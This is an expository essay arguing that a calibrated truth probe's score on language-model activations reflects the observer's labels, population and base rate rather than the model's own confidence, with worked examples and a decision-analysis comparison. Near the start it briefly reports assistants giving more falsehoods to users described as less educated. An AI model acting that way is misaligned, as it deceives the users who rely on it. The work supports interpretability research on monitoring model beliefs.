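# Calibrated truth probes: the observer's probability or the language model's own confidence

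## What are a truth probe, calibration and a credence?

A truth probe is a small classifier that maps a language model's internal activations to a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that a given statement is true. Researchers fit such probes because a language model's text doesn't reliably reflect the information inside the model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point to assistants that produce more falsehoods when the prompt describes a less-educated user, and they want a technique that determines from a model's internals whether it believes a statement. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. Whether we can also say that the model is 80% confident in those statements depends on what a probe, calibration and confidence are.

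### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's vectors and outputs new ones (Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). These vectors are called activations. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the full stop of "The city of Paris is in France." can carry information about the whole sentence.

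The model uses the last layer's vector at the last token to compute one number for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. This distribution over the next token is the model's entire output. To produce text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Pre-training on internet text adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. It does not score the model on whether sentences are true, and a false statement can get a higher probability than a true one. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to its text. For sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation was 0.85. For sentences of this form with "not" added, it was −0.63, because after "The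 city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

### How an observer fits a truth probe

The observer, meaning whoever fits the probe and reads its scores, starts from statements whose truth is already settled. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use sentences about cities and sums, each with a label of 1 for true or 0 for false. They run every sentence through the model and save one activation vector h, taken at the final token in a chosen layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that they study most closely, has 32 layers, and h is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear truth probe turns h into a score s by the formula

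s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding up the results. The outer part of the formula squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 0.4 becomes about 0.6, and a sum of 3.5 becomes 0.97. Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b that bring the scores close to the labels, with a penalty that grows steeply when the probe gives a high score to a false statement or a low one to a true statement. (Poulis and colleagues leave out b but first subtract the average activation from every h, which amounts to setting b to −w times that average.)

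Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that a probe is a separate model that receives the language model's internal state but not the prompt. They compare using one to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. The observer supplies the labels used to fit the probe, and fitting it does not change the language model or the text it produces.

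### Calibration and ranking

*TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration, gives the standard definition as a formula. Write Y = 1 if the statement is true; a score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | score = q) = q

for every value q that the score takes. Among statements scored 0.8, then, 80% are true. Since a real test set rarely contains many statements with exactly the same score, observers sort the scores into bins and compare averages. Here is an invented probe tested on 1,000 statements:

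| Scores from | Statements | Average score | Fraction true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
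| 0.8 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the statements. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) defines it over ten bins, as here. The top bin contributes 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006, the one below it contributes 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, and the total for all ten is 0.022. This probe is well calibrated, though its probabilities at the upper end are slightly too high. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, calls the measure "estimated calibration error" instead, because it is computed from a finite sample and only approximates the true gap.

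The Brier score is computed without bins, as the average of (s − y)² over all statements, where s is the probe's score for a statement and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If s is 0.97, the squared error is 0.0009 for a true statement and 0.94 for a false one.

Both measures depend on the size of the scores, whereas AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 mean that the ranking is upside down. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on plain city sentences in layers 4 to 10 of Llama. The probes ranked other plain city sentences almost perfectly, but their AUROC fell to about 0 on sentences containing "not". The early-layer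 probes had evidently picked up something that goes with truth only in the plain sentences.

A probe can be well calibrated but poor at ranking, or the reverse. Take ten statements, five true and five false. One probe scores all ten at 0.5. Its ECE is 0 because half the statements are true, but it does not separate true from false, so its AUROC is 0.5. A second probe scores the true statements at 0.4 and the false ones at 0.3. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.45, because everything scored 0.4 is true and nothing scored 0.3 is. The Brier score, which responds to both properties, is slightly better for the second probe, at 0.225 against 0.25. An observer with some labelled outcomes can also recalibrate the second probe by mapping each score to the observed frequency of true statements at that score, so that 0.4 becomes 1 and 0.3 becomes 0. Recalibration cannot help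 the first probe, because it gives every statement the same score.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a language model trained to forecast news events. They fitted a probe to predict whether the model's forecast would prove correct (a slightly different target from the truth of a given statement) and compared its scores with the probabilities the model wrote. The two ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the written probabilities. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the written probabilities. Forecasts that the model gave a probability of around 0.93 came true only 70% of the time.

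### Credence

The word "confidence" applies primarily to people. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a proposition a credence and put it on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The number gets its meaning from the credence's role in the person's life.

A traveller with a credence of 0.6 that a museum opens on Mondays would think $60 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it does. If someone asks her, she says "probably" and suggests phoning ahead. If the trip costs her $10 and a visit is worth $30 to her, she goes, because the expected value of the visit is 0.6 × $30, or $18. With a credence of 0.2, it would be $6 and she would stay at home. Then she finds a listing that shows Monday hours. If she thinks such a listing would appear nine times in ten when the museum opens on Mondays and three times in ten when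 it doesn't (out-of-date listings are common), her credence should rise to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.82. This is her posterior, the probability after she has taken the evidence into account, and it should now determine what she would pay for the bet and whether she makes the trip.

Betting has had a special place among these roles. In a simple version of the link, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone with credence *a* in a claim would accept a price of $100 × *a* for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. The link also gives a reason for credences to follow the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $75 for a bet on the claim and $30 for a bet on its denial, and would lose $5 whether or not the claim was true, because exactly one of the bets would pay $100.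 Still, a person who hates gambling may refuse a cheap bet on something she is nearly sure of. According to Titelbaum's *Precise Credences*, the statistician Bruno de Finetti once defined a credence as the rate at which someone would bet, but philosophers now tend to treat betting as one aspect of a state also connected to desires, intentions, other beliefs and many kinds of behaviour.

The Brier score gives another way to measure a person's credence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a scheme that pays someone who announces the number x $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.6 expects 76 cents from announcing 0.6 and only 67 cents from announcing 0.9, so if she wants the most money on average, she does best to announce her real credence. The scheme does not work for a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care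 about it. This is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking at the activations instead, though whether language models have credences at all is disputed.

### Three numbers called "the model's confidence"

Researchers also use the word "confidence" for two numbers other than the probe score, both taken from the model's output.

The stated confidence is the answer the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "95%". The model samples this answer token by token from its output distribution, like any other text, so a second run may give "90%".

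The answer probability is calculated from the distribution. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) asks a model whether a statement is correct, with option A for "correct" and option B for "incorrect", and divides the probability of the token A by the sum of the probabilities of A and B. If A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.08, the answer probability is 0.9. Keeling and Street object to treating a number like this as a credence, because it attaches to a token rather than to a proposition, as a credence does. "Sure" and "absolutely" would also have affirmed the claim, and "probably" expresses a different attitude that is hard to include in the same sum. Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also change the number.

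The observer computes the probe score from the language model's activations, using weights that she fitted to her own labels. The score does not appear in the model's output.

These numbers often disagree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with both behavioural and probe-based measures (a pooled correlation of 0.086), while the behavioural and probe-based measures agreed moderately in most settings. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with signals drawn mainly from token probabilities, across 10 tasks and 30 models, and concludes that stated confidence is a "lossy channel" for the internal signal. This assumes that the internal signal is the model's confidence and the statement is a poor copy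 of it, which a low correlation alone cannot establish. Calibration doesn't reliably show whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better signal either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of the two reached opposite conclusions, and shows that the better-looking signal can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

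Suppose a calibrated truth probe gives "Paris is in France" a score of 0.97 and gives an obscure claim about the birthplace of a minor eighteenth-century composer a score of 0.6. The 0.6 could be the probability that someone with the model's activations and the labelled examples should assign to the claim (the observer's reading), or the language model's own confidence that the claim is true (the model's reading).

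## Whose probability does a calibrated probe report?

A calibrated probe score is the share of true statements among those the probe gives that score. The 0.6 for the claim about the composer's birthplace therefore depends on the observer's labels, the population she drew her statements from, and the kind of probe she fitted, while the language model contributes only the activations.

### What the score estimates

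As before, Y is a statement's truth value, 1 or 0, and h is its activation vector. The observer wants the function g that turns h into a score and has the smallest expected loss over the population her labelled statements came from. She approximates it by choosing the function with the smallest average loss on those statements.

Take one activation vector, and suppose that 60% of the statements in the population that produce it are true. If the probe outputs g for that vector, the expected squared error is

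0.6 × (1 − g)² + 0.4 × g² = (g − 0.6)² + 0.24.

This expression equals 0.24 at g = 0.6, 0.28 at g = 0.8 and 0.40 at g = 1. The 0.24 remains whatever g is, because this vector alone doesn't determine which of the statements are true. With any other fraction q in place of 0.6, the expression becomes (g − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at g = q.

Observers usually fit a logistic probe by minimising the log loss, which is −log g for a true statement and −log(1 − g) for a false one. Its expected value is therefore −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g). The slope of this curve is (g − q) / (g(1 − g)), which is negative when g is below q and positive when g is above it, so the minimum is again at g = q. *Classifier Calibration* classes both losses as strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by giving the true probabilities.

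An observer who may use any function of h can choose the best value for each vector separately. Since Y is always 0 or 1, the fraction q of true statements at h is also the average of Y at h, written E[Y | h]. The function with the smallest expected loss is therefore

g*(h) = E[Y | h] = P(Y = 1 | h).

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove this for probes that predict whether a model's written reasoning will end in a correct answer. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) expresses the same target as the probability of a class given a set of information. The best probability for a statement can therefore change with the information used.

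The derivation would still hold if h were a list of word counts, or anything else that varies from statement to statement. Subhnil and colleagues built a predictor that uses no activations, only eleven features of the reasoning text, such as how often the model writes a sentence that checks earlier work. For two Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems, this predictor reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, against 0.81 for the probe on activations. It would be odd to call the text predictor's output the language model's confidence, yet that output has the same mathematical standing as the probe's.

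### Calibration is a weaker property

The ideal score E[Y | h] is always calibrated. Collect all the activation vectors for which it equals 0.8. Among the statements behind each of these vectors, 80% are true, so 80% of the whole collection is true as well. In symbols, with s = E[Y | h],

E[Y | s] = E[ E[Y | h] | s ] = s.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose that a model's activations take only four patterns, each equally common, and that four observers fit four probes:

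| Activation pattern | Fraction true | Exact probe | Coarse probe | Mixed probe | Constant probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

All four are perfectly calibrated. The mixed probe, for instance, gives 0.6 to statements with pattern A or C, and 60% of those statements are true. But a statement with pattern B gets 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the probe. If calibration were enough to make a score the model's own confidence, the model would have four different degrees of confidence in the same statement at once. The four scores are consistent if each is the probability that the statement is true given what that probe distinguishes.

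*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) warns that calibration is easily confused with matching E[Y | h], which is much harder to achieve.

The limiting case is a constant probe, which always outputs the base rate, the share of true statements in the population. This makes it perfectly calibrated. If 10% of the statements were true, it would output 0.1 for every statement, including "Paris is in France". It doesn't use the activations, so its scores would be the same with a different language model or with none. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue from this case that calibration metrics should play no part in judging how good a set of probabilities is. They recommend average proper scores such as the Brier score instead.

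Someone who favours reading the probability as the model's own could follow that advice and say that only the exact probe, with its Brier score of 0.15, reports the model's confidence. They would then be giving up the claim that calibration is sufficient, and they would need a probe that observers rarely have.

### What a linear probe and a finite sample leave out

A linear probe gives equal scores to any two statements with the same weighted sum w·h. It matches E[Y | h] only if the log-odds of truth are a linear function of h.

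A linear probe can be perfectly calibrated and still miss information in the activations. Suppose the activations consisted of two numbers, one recording whether the named city is in the named country and the other whether the sentence contains "not", with all four combinations equally common. Together the two numbers determine whether each sentence is true, so E[Y | h] is always 0 or 1. But neither number is informative alone, so the linear probe with the lowest expected loss outputs 0.5 for every sentence. This probe is perfectly calibrated because half the sentences are true.

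A probe can still be calibrated despite this kind of loss, because calibration doesn't require finding the true probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out that the restricted families of functions used in practice are unlikely to contain those probabilities. They prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would reduce its proper loss by much. An observer can meet this condition by adjusting the probe's final outputs, without getting any closer to E[Y | h].

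Another gap between the score and E[Y | h] arises when the probe judges fixed statements. A statement such as "Paris is in France" has a single truth value. If every statement in the population produces a different activation vector, each vector corresponds to one truth value, and E[Y | h] is always 0 or 1. A calibrated score of 0.6 then means that 60% of the statements with that score are true. The language model may or may not distinguish those statements from one another. Calibration therefore supports reading the score as P(Y = 1 | s), the probability of truth given the score, but not as P(Y = 1 | h), the probability given the full activations.

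Limited data adds errors of its own. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, fitted linear probes to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used 400 medical exam questions, each paired with one correct and one incorrect answer, which makes 800 training examples. An activation vector in the largest of these models has 4,096 entries. With more weights than examples, an observer can usually find weights that separate the training examples perfectly, even by accidental patterns, and scores fitted in this way run too close to 0 and 1. (A penalty on large weights, which Mishra and colleagues used, limits this but need not prevent it.)

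On new questions in the same textbook style, the probes ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.775. Their scores were far from calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.341 over four models and four styles of writing. Mishra and colleagues recalibrated the scores by Platt scaling, which passes them through a logistic curve fitted to labelled outcomes. This lowered the average ECE to 0.135, but the ECE was still above 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration, in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC by only 0.037 on average, so linearity was probably not the main limitation.

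In some work the probability scale comes entirely from recalibration. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe whose raw scores are not probabilities. It fits a second model on separate labelled statements to predict the correct class from those scores, and takes that model's outputs as the probabilities. Calibration also depends on the probe's design. Sarfati and colleagues compared ways of pooling activations from the same forecasting model, and found that probes based on attention discriminated well but were persistently overconfident, while probes based on covariances discriminated equally well and were much better calibrated.

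### A posterior for someone who doesn't know the answer

Suppose an observer knows only that the composer claim scored 0.6 and that 60% of the labelled statements with this score were true. She treats the claim as another draw from the same population, so her posterior probability that it is true should be 0.6. A music historian who has the same information, but has also found the baptism record in another town, will assign the claim a probability close to 0.

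The score is the posterior that the probe's trainer would have for a statement if she knew only its score. Her actual probability can differ because she may know more. If the composer claim is in her training set with the label 0, for example, she already knows that it is false, even though its score is 0.6. She may also read a new statement and recognise it as false.

Even partial knowledge about a sentence can change the probability an observer should assign to its being true. Mishra and colleagues found that their probes systematically rejected correct sentences containing an explicit negation. An observer who learns that a low-scoring sentence contains "not" should therefore trust the low score less, although the score has not changed.

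The population is also partly a matter of choice. Ferrer and Ramos argue that, outside simulations, nobody has access to the true distribution of the data. An analyst has only a reference distribution, a prediction about unseen cases that she gets by choosing modelling assumptions and fitting them to a dataset. Ferrer and Ramos follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes in calling this a distribution *for* data rather than *of* data, because it comes from the assumptions and the dataset and is not an intrinsic property of the unseen cases. Two careful observers with the same activations and the same finite set of labels can therefore choose different assumptions and arrive at somewhat different posteriors, so a fitted probe score is one estimate among several reasonable ones.

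Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, makes a similar distinction for probabilities taken from a model's output. In his medical example, a language model gives a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. After the prompt is reworded, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The total, 0.60 in both cases, is the probability that the model produces one of these phrases. A mapping fitted to reference cases might convert it into a probability of 0.51 that the patient's case is urgent. The mapping is meant to estimate a posterior that Dixon defines using a probability model and the evidence about the patient, independently of the language model. He explicitly claims no access to the language model's "true belief".

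The labels matter as much as the population. When Mishra and colleagues shuffled them and refitted the probe to the same activations, the average AUROC dropped to 0.488, about chance. Even correct labels may differ from what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as flawed the assumption that ground-truth labels are faithful proxies for a model's knowledge. Suppose a model has absorbed a popular myth and treats it as fact, but its activations also mark the sentence as the kind that appears in lists of myths. An observer who labels such sentences false can fit a probe that gives this one a 0.1 probability of being true. That would be a good probability for her to use, but it wouldn't accurately describe how the model treats the myth.

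### The same activations with a different base rate

Now suppose that an observer fits a probe to balanced data, half true and half false, and that its scores are calibrated. A score of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio says how many times more common this score is among true statements than among false ones. With balanced data the odds before the evidence are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

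She then uses the probe on a population in which only 10% of statements are true. Within each class, true and false, the activations follow the same distribution as before. The likelihood ratio is still 4, but the odds before the evidence are now 0.1 to 0.9, and the result is

4 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44, and 0.44 / (1 + 0.44) = 0.31.

Counting statements gives the same answer. Suppose 8% of true statements and 2% of false ones score 0.8. Among 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, 80 true and 20 false ones get this score, so 80% of those are true. Among 200 true and 1,800 false statements, 16 true and 36 false ones get it, so only 31% are true.

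| Score on balanced data | Corrected score, 10% true | Corrected score, 90% true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.997 |

For a linear probe, the observer makes the whole correction by subtracting the logarithm of 9, about 2.2, from b. The probe's weights w stay the same. A sum of 1.39, which used to give 0.8, becomes −0.81, which gives 0.31. The language model's weights, input and activations don't change, so the drop from 0.8 to 0.31 does not reflect a change in the model's confidence.

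Statisticians call this change in the population prior probability shift or label shift, and they routinely correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier used during an outbreak, when the same observations should lead to a higher probability of disease. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even a classifier that outputs the exact conditional probability in the original population needs correcting in the new one. Therefore, restricting the claim that a calibrated probe reports the model's own confidence to exact probes doesn't save it, except where the exact probability is 0 or 1, which a new base rate strictly between 0 and 1 would leave unchanged.

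Base rates in published experiments are often design decisions. The medical test sets of Mishra and colleagues are half true because they include one correct and one incorrect answer per question. In the mathematics experiments of Subhnil and colleagues, the larger model solved about 83% of the problems it attempted, so the odds that an answer is correct are almost 5 to 1 before anyone looks at the activations. If both probes were perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.8 would mean odds of 4 to 1 in either dataset. The activations would have raised the odds fourfold in the medical data but slightly lowered them in the mathematics data.

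The arithmetic works only if the activations keep the same distribution within each class, and often they don't. When Mishra and colleagues moved their probes to a second collection of exam questions, the AUROC fell by 0.21 on average, to between 0.52 and 0.60. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so the activations of correct and incorrect answers must have been distributed differently in the new collection, and adjusting b would not fix that. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study language models that grade other models' answers. They describe calibration as "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge", and prove that guaranteeing it on a new population requires either labels from that population or some assumption about how it relates to the old one. The probe's score therefore depends even more on which population the observer has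 in mind.

### Doesn't a credence depend on a prior too?

Someone who takes the probe score to be the model's own confidence can object that people's confidence also depends on a prior. The traveller who found a listing with Monday hours went from a credence of 0.6 to 0.82. Had she started at 0.2, the same listing would have taken her only to 0.43. Either credence would be her own, so a probe score's dependence on a base rate doesn't by itself show that the score isn't the model's credence.

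This is right, but the prior in the base-rate example is the observer's. The traveller's prior changes only when she reads something, remembers something or thinks again. When the observer subtracts 2.2 from b, nothing changes in the language model. If the model has anything like a prior about how often statements are true, it must come from the model's weights or the text in its prompt, and both stay the same. Telling the model in the prompt that nine in ten of the following statements are false would be a different experiment, because it would change the activations and might also change the model's confidence.

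Calibration can't show which base rate matches the model's own prior, so it can't support a defender who singles out that rate as the right one. The score and the model's confidence could perhaps coincide at that rate. But the original probe is calibrated for a population with 50% true statements and the adjusted probe for one with 10%, and neither result is evidence about which prior, if any, the model has. That evidence would have to come from somewhere else. The base-rate example is compatible with the model having a degree of confidence, which may even be 0.8. But we can't infer that the model is 80% confident from a calibrated score of 0.8, because the same inference from the adjusted probe's score would give 31% for the same model in the same state.

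### Representation sufficiency

Reading a probe as a conditional expectation takes one more assumption when the probe is used to learn about the model's own chance of success. Subhnil and colleagues studied this case by having Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. They fitted a probe to predict, at each step, whether the final answer will be correct. The quantity of interest is V, the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the text so far. Unlike the truth of "Paris is in France", the correctness of the final answer can vary between runs, because the model samples its tokens at random.

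The best possible probe outputs E[Y | h], which is the average of V over all the partial solutions that produce the same activations at the places the probe reads. This average equals V only if those activations keep all the information in the text so far that bears on whether the answer will be correct, a condition Subhnil and colleagues call representation sufficiency. Suppose two equally common partial solutions produce identical activations there, but one leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other 50%. The best probe outputs 0.7 for both, which is calibrated but wrong about V in each case.

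Subhnil and colleagues don't test the condition, and they note that reading one token position per step at two fixed layers can discard relevant information. In about half of their solutions, an alignment error made the probe read a token from an earlier step instead of the final one. The probe was still well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. Good calibration can't confirm sufficiency, because a probe that always output the base rate would also be calibrated.

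The low average error also hides large errors on one kind of failure. Some attempts start well and then reach a step after which almost no continuation succeeds. At the end of 81% of these attempts, the larger model's probe still gave a score of at least 0.5. Someone who sampled 16 continuations from the same point would typically see at most one success and assign a much lower probability.

A second probe was fitted to the same activations, but its training labels for the incorrect attempts were the success rates of sampled continuations. It ranked the failures differently. The researchers compared these doomed attempts with near misses, in which a correct answer remained within reach until the end. The original probe scored a randomly chosen doomed attempt above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time, and the second probe did so 40% of the time. The two probes share an architecture,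 but the researchers chose different labels, attention masks, step weights and training schedules for them, so the labels may not be the only cause.

If representation sufficiency held and a probe recovered V exactly, the result would be a fact about the language model, but that fact would be its success rate rather than its confidence. A darts player who hits the bullseye one time in ten may be quite sure her next dart will hit. An observer who has watched her throw can give the right probability, 0.1, without knowing how confident she is.

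## How do an adviser's probability and the listener's differ?

Decision analysts study how people should choose under uncertainty, and they often have to work with a probability that comes from someone else, such as a doctor's estimate of the chance of appendicitis or a meteorologist's estimate of the chance of rain. The listener may want to know how likely the event is, or how confident the adviser is. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, built a model with a separate calculation for each.

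### The meteorologist's 2/3

Suppose a meteorologist gives a 2/3 probability of rain on many days, and it rains on only half of them. If he were calibrated, it would rain on about two-thirds of them. Lindley and colleagues point out that his forecasts may still be informative. A listener who knows his record just has to remember that "his 2/3 actually means 1/2".

The 1/2 is the listener's probability, which she can work out from the record and act on without telling the meteorologist. If he means what he announces, he still believes that rain is twice as likely as no rain, and he would pay $60 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains. The listener would pay at most $50. Her 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't describe his confidence, which is the badly calibrated 2/3 he announced. So even for a person, who certainly has degrees of confidence, good calibration doesn't show that a probability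 is his own.

The same record could also mean that the meteorologist is only 50% confident on these days and habitually says "two-thirds" when he feels that way. The recalibrated number would then match his confidence. Lindley and colleagues call his error an improper use of the probability scale, which would also fit this explanation. The rain record is the same under both explanations, so more rain data can't show which is right. Someone would have to study the meteorologist, for instance by offering him bets.

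### The internal and external approaches

In the model, A is an event, such as rain tomorrow, and π is the subject's "true" probability for A. Lindley and colleagues assume that his true probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The probability he states is q, and his stated probabilities need not be coherent. For example, he might give a probability of 0.4 to rain on Monday and 0.8 to rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday, but then give rain on both days 0.2 instead of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

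An investigator hears q but can't observe π. She has coherent probabilities of her own, written p, and she has to make three judgements:

- p(A), how likely the event is before she hears the subject;
- p(π | A), which true probabilities she expects him to have if the event will happen, and likewise if it won't;
- p(q | π), how closely she expects his stated number to match his true probability.

Lindley and colleagues also assume that q, the probability the subject states, depends on the weather only through π, what he really thinks. Once the investigator knows π, she therefore learns nothing more about rain from q.

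In the internal approach, she estimates the subject's true probability:

p(π | q) ∝ p(q | π) × p(π).

In the external approach, she revises her own probability for the event:

p(A | q) ∝ p(q | A) × p(A).

(The sign ∝ means that she rescales the results to sum to 1.) The subject can also be the investigator in the internal approach, when he notices that his numbers conflict and wants to correct them, but in the external approach he has "no role except as the provider of data".

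The two approaches need different evidence. Lindley and colleagues asked a man for the probabilities that he would die of cancer, heart disease, a stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural cause. His answers added up to 0.83, but coherent probabilities would add up to 1 because the five causes cover every possibility. If all five answers are equally precise, the internal approach raises each by 0.034, a fifth of the missing 0.17, so his 0.08 for an unnatural death becomes 0.114. This calculation uses no information about how anyone died. Lindley and colleagues list the American death rates alongside his answers, but warn against treating those rates as the correct probabilities because, for example, someone with a history of heart trouble has a higher probability of dying from it.

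The external approach needs information about outcomes, or at least the investigator's opinion about them. She has to judge what the subject tends to say when the event will happen and when it won't.

A worked example shows how far apart the results can be. The investigator thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. She expects the meteorologist's true probability to vary around 0.73 when rain is coming and around 0.27 when it isn't, and she allows for some error in how he states it. Lindley and colleagues calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the two averages are 1 and −1. The true values vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the stated values vary around the true ones with a standard deviation of 0.5.

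| Meteorologist states | Internal estimate of his true probability | Investigator's own probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The estimate of the meteorologist's own confidence stays close to the number he states because it corrects only for errors in how he states it. The investigator gets her own probability of rain by multiplying the stated log-odds by 1.6. The meteorologist states 0.82 much more often before rainy days than before dry ones, so the statement justifies more confidence in rain than he has himself.

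Their probabilities would differ even if his statements contained no error. By the same formulas, if she learned that his true probability was 0.67, she should assign rain a probability of 0.80. Lindley and colleagues show that she can use the internal estimate as her own probability if p(A | π) = π, that is, if she would adopt his true probability on learning it. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the difference between the two average log-odds is 2 and would have to equal the variance of the true log-odds, which is 1.

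Their most extreme case is a meteorologist who announces 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one. A listener who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6, although the meteorologist is only 60% confident. Recalibration likewise turned a score of 0.4 into certainty that a statement was true, for the probe that scored every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.3.

### The expert problem

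When an expert gives a probability for an event, the listener has to decide what her own should now be. Decision analysts call this the expert problem. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Peter Morris proposed a simple answer for the case of one expert and a continuous quantity, such as the amount of rain. If the expert is calibrated, the listener multiplies his probabilities by her own prior ones and rescales the result. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (1983), Morris tried to use a set of axioms to derive a method for combining the probabilities of events.

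Applied to a single event, multiplication works like the earlier correction for base rates. A listener who starts at 0.1 and hears 0.8 gets

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

Multiplying the listener's odds by the expert's makes sense if the expert started from even odds and reached 0.8 using evidence independent of the listener's. But suppose both started from even odds, looked at the same radar map and arrived at 0.8. Multiplying would take the listener to 0.94, though she has learned nothing new from the expert and should stay at 0.8.

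This dependence is Robert Clemen's main objection in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986). Morris wanted to spare the listener from having to judge how likely the expert's report is under each hypothesis. Clemen argues that she must make that judgement to calibrate the expert's information properly. *Expert Resolution* (1986) introduces the exchange of four papers and a rejoinder to which his paper belongs. Mark Schervish showed in *Comments on Some Axioms for Combining Expert Judgments* that Morris's axioms contradict one another. In *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, Lindley traced a conflict between the discrete and continuous cases to one of the axioms.

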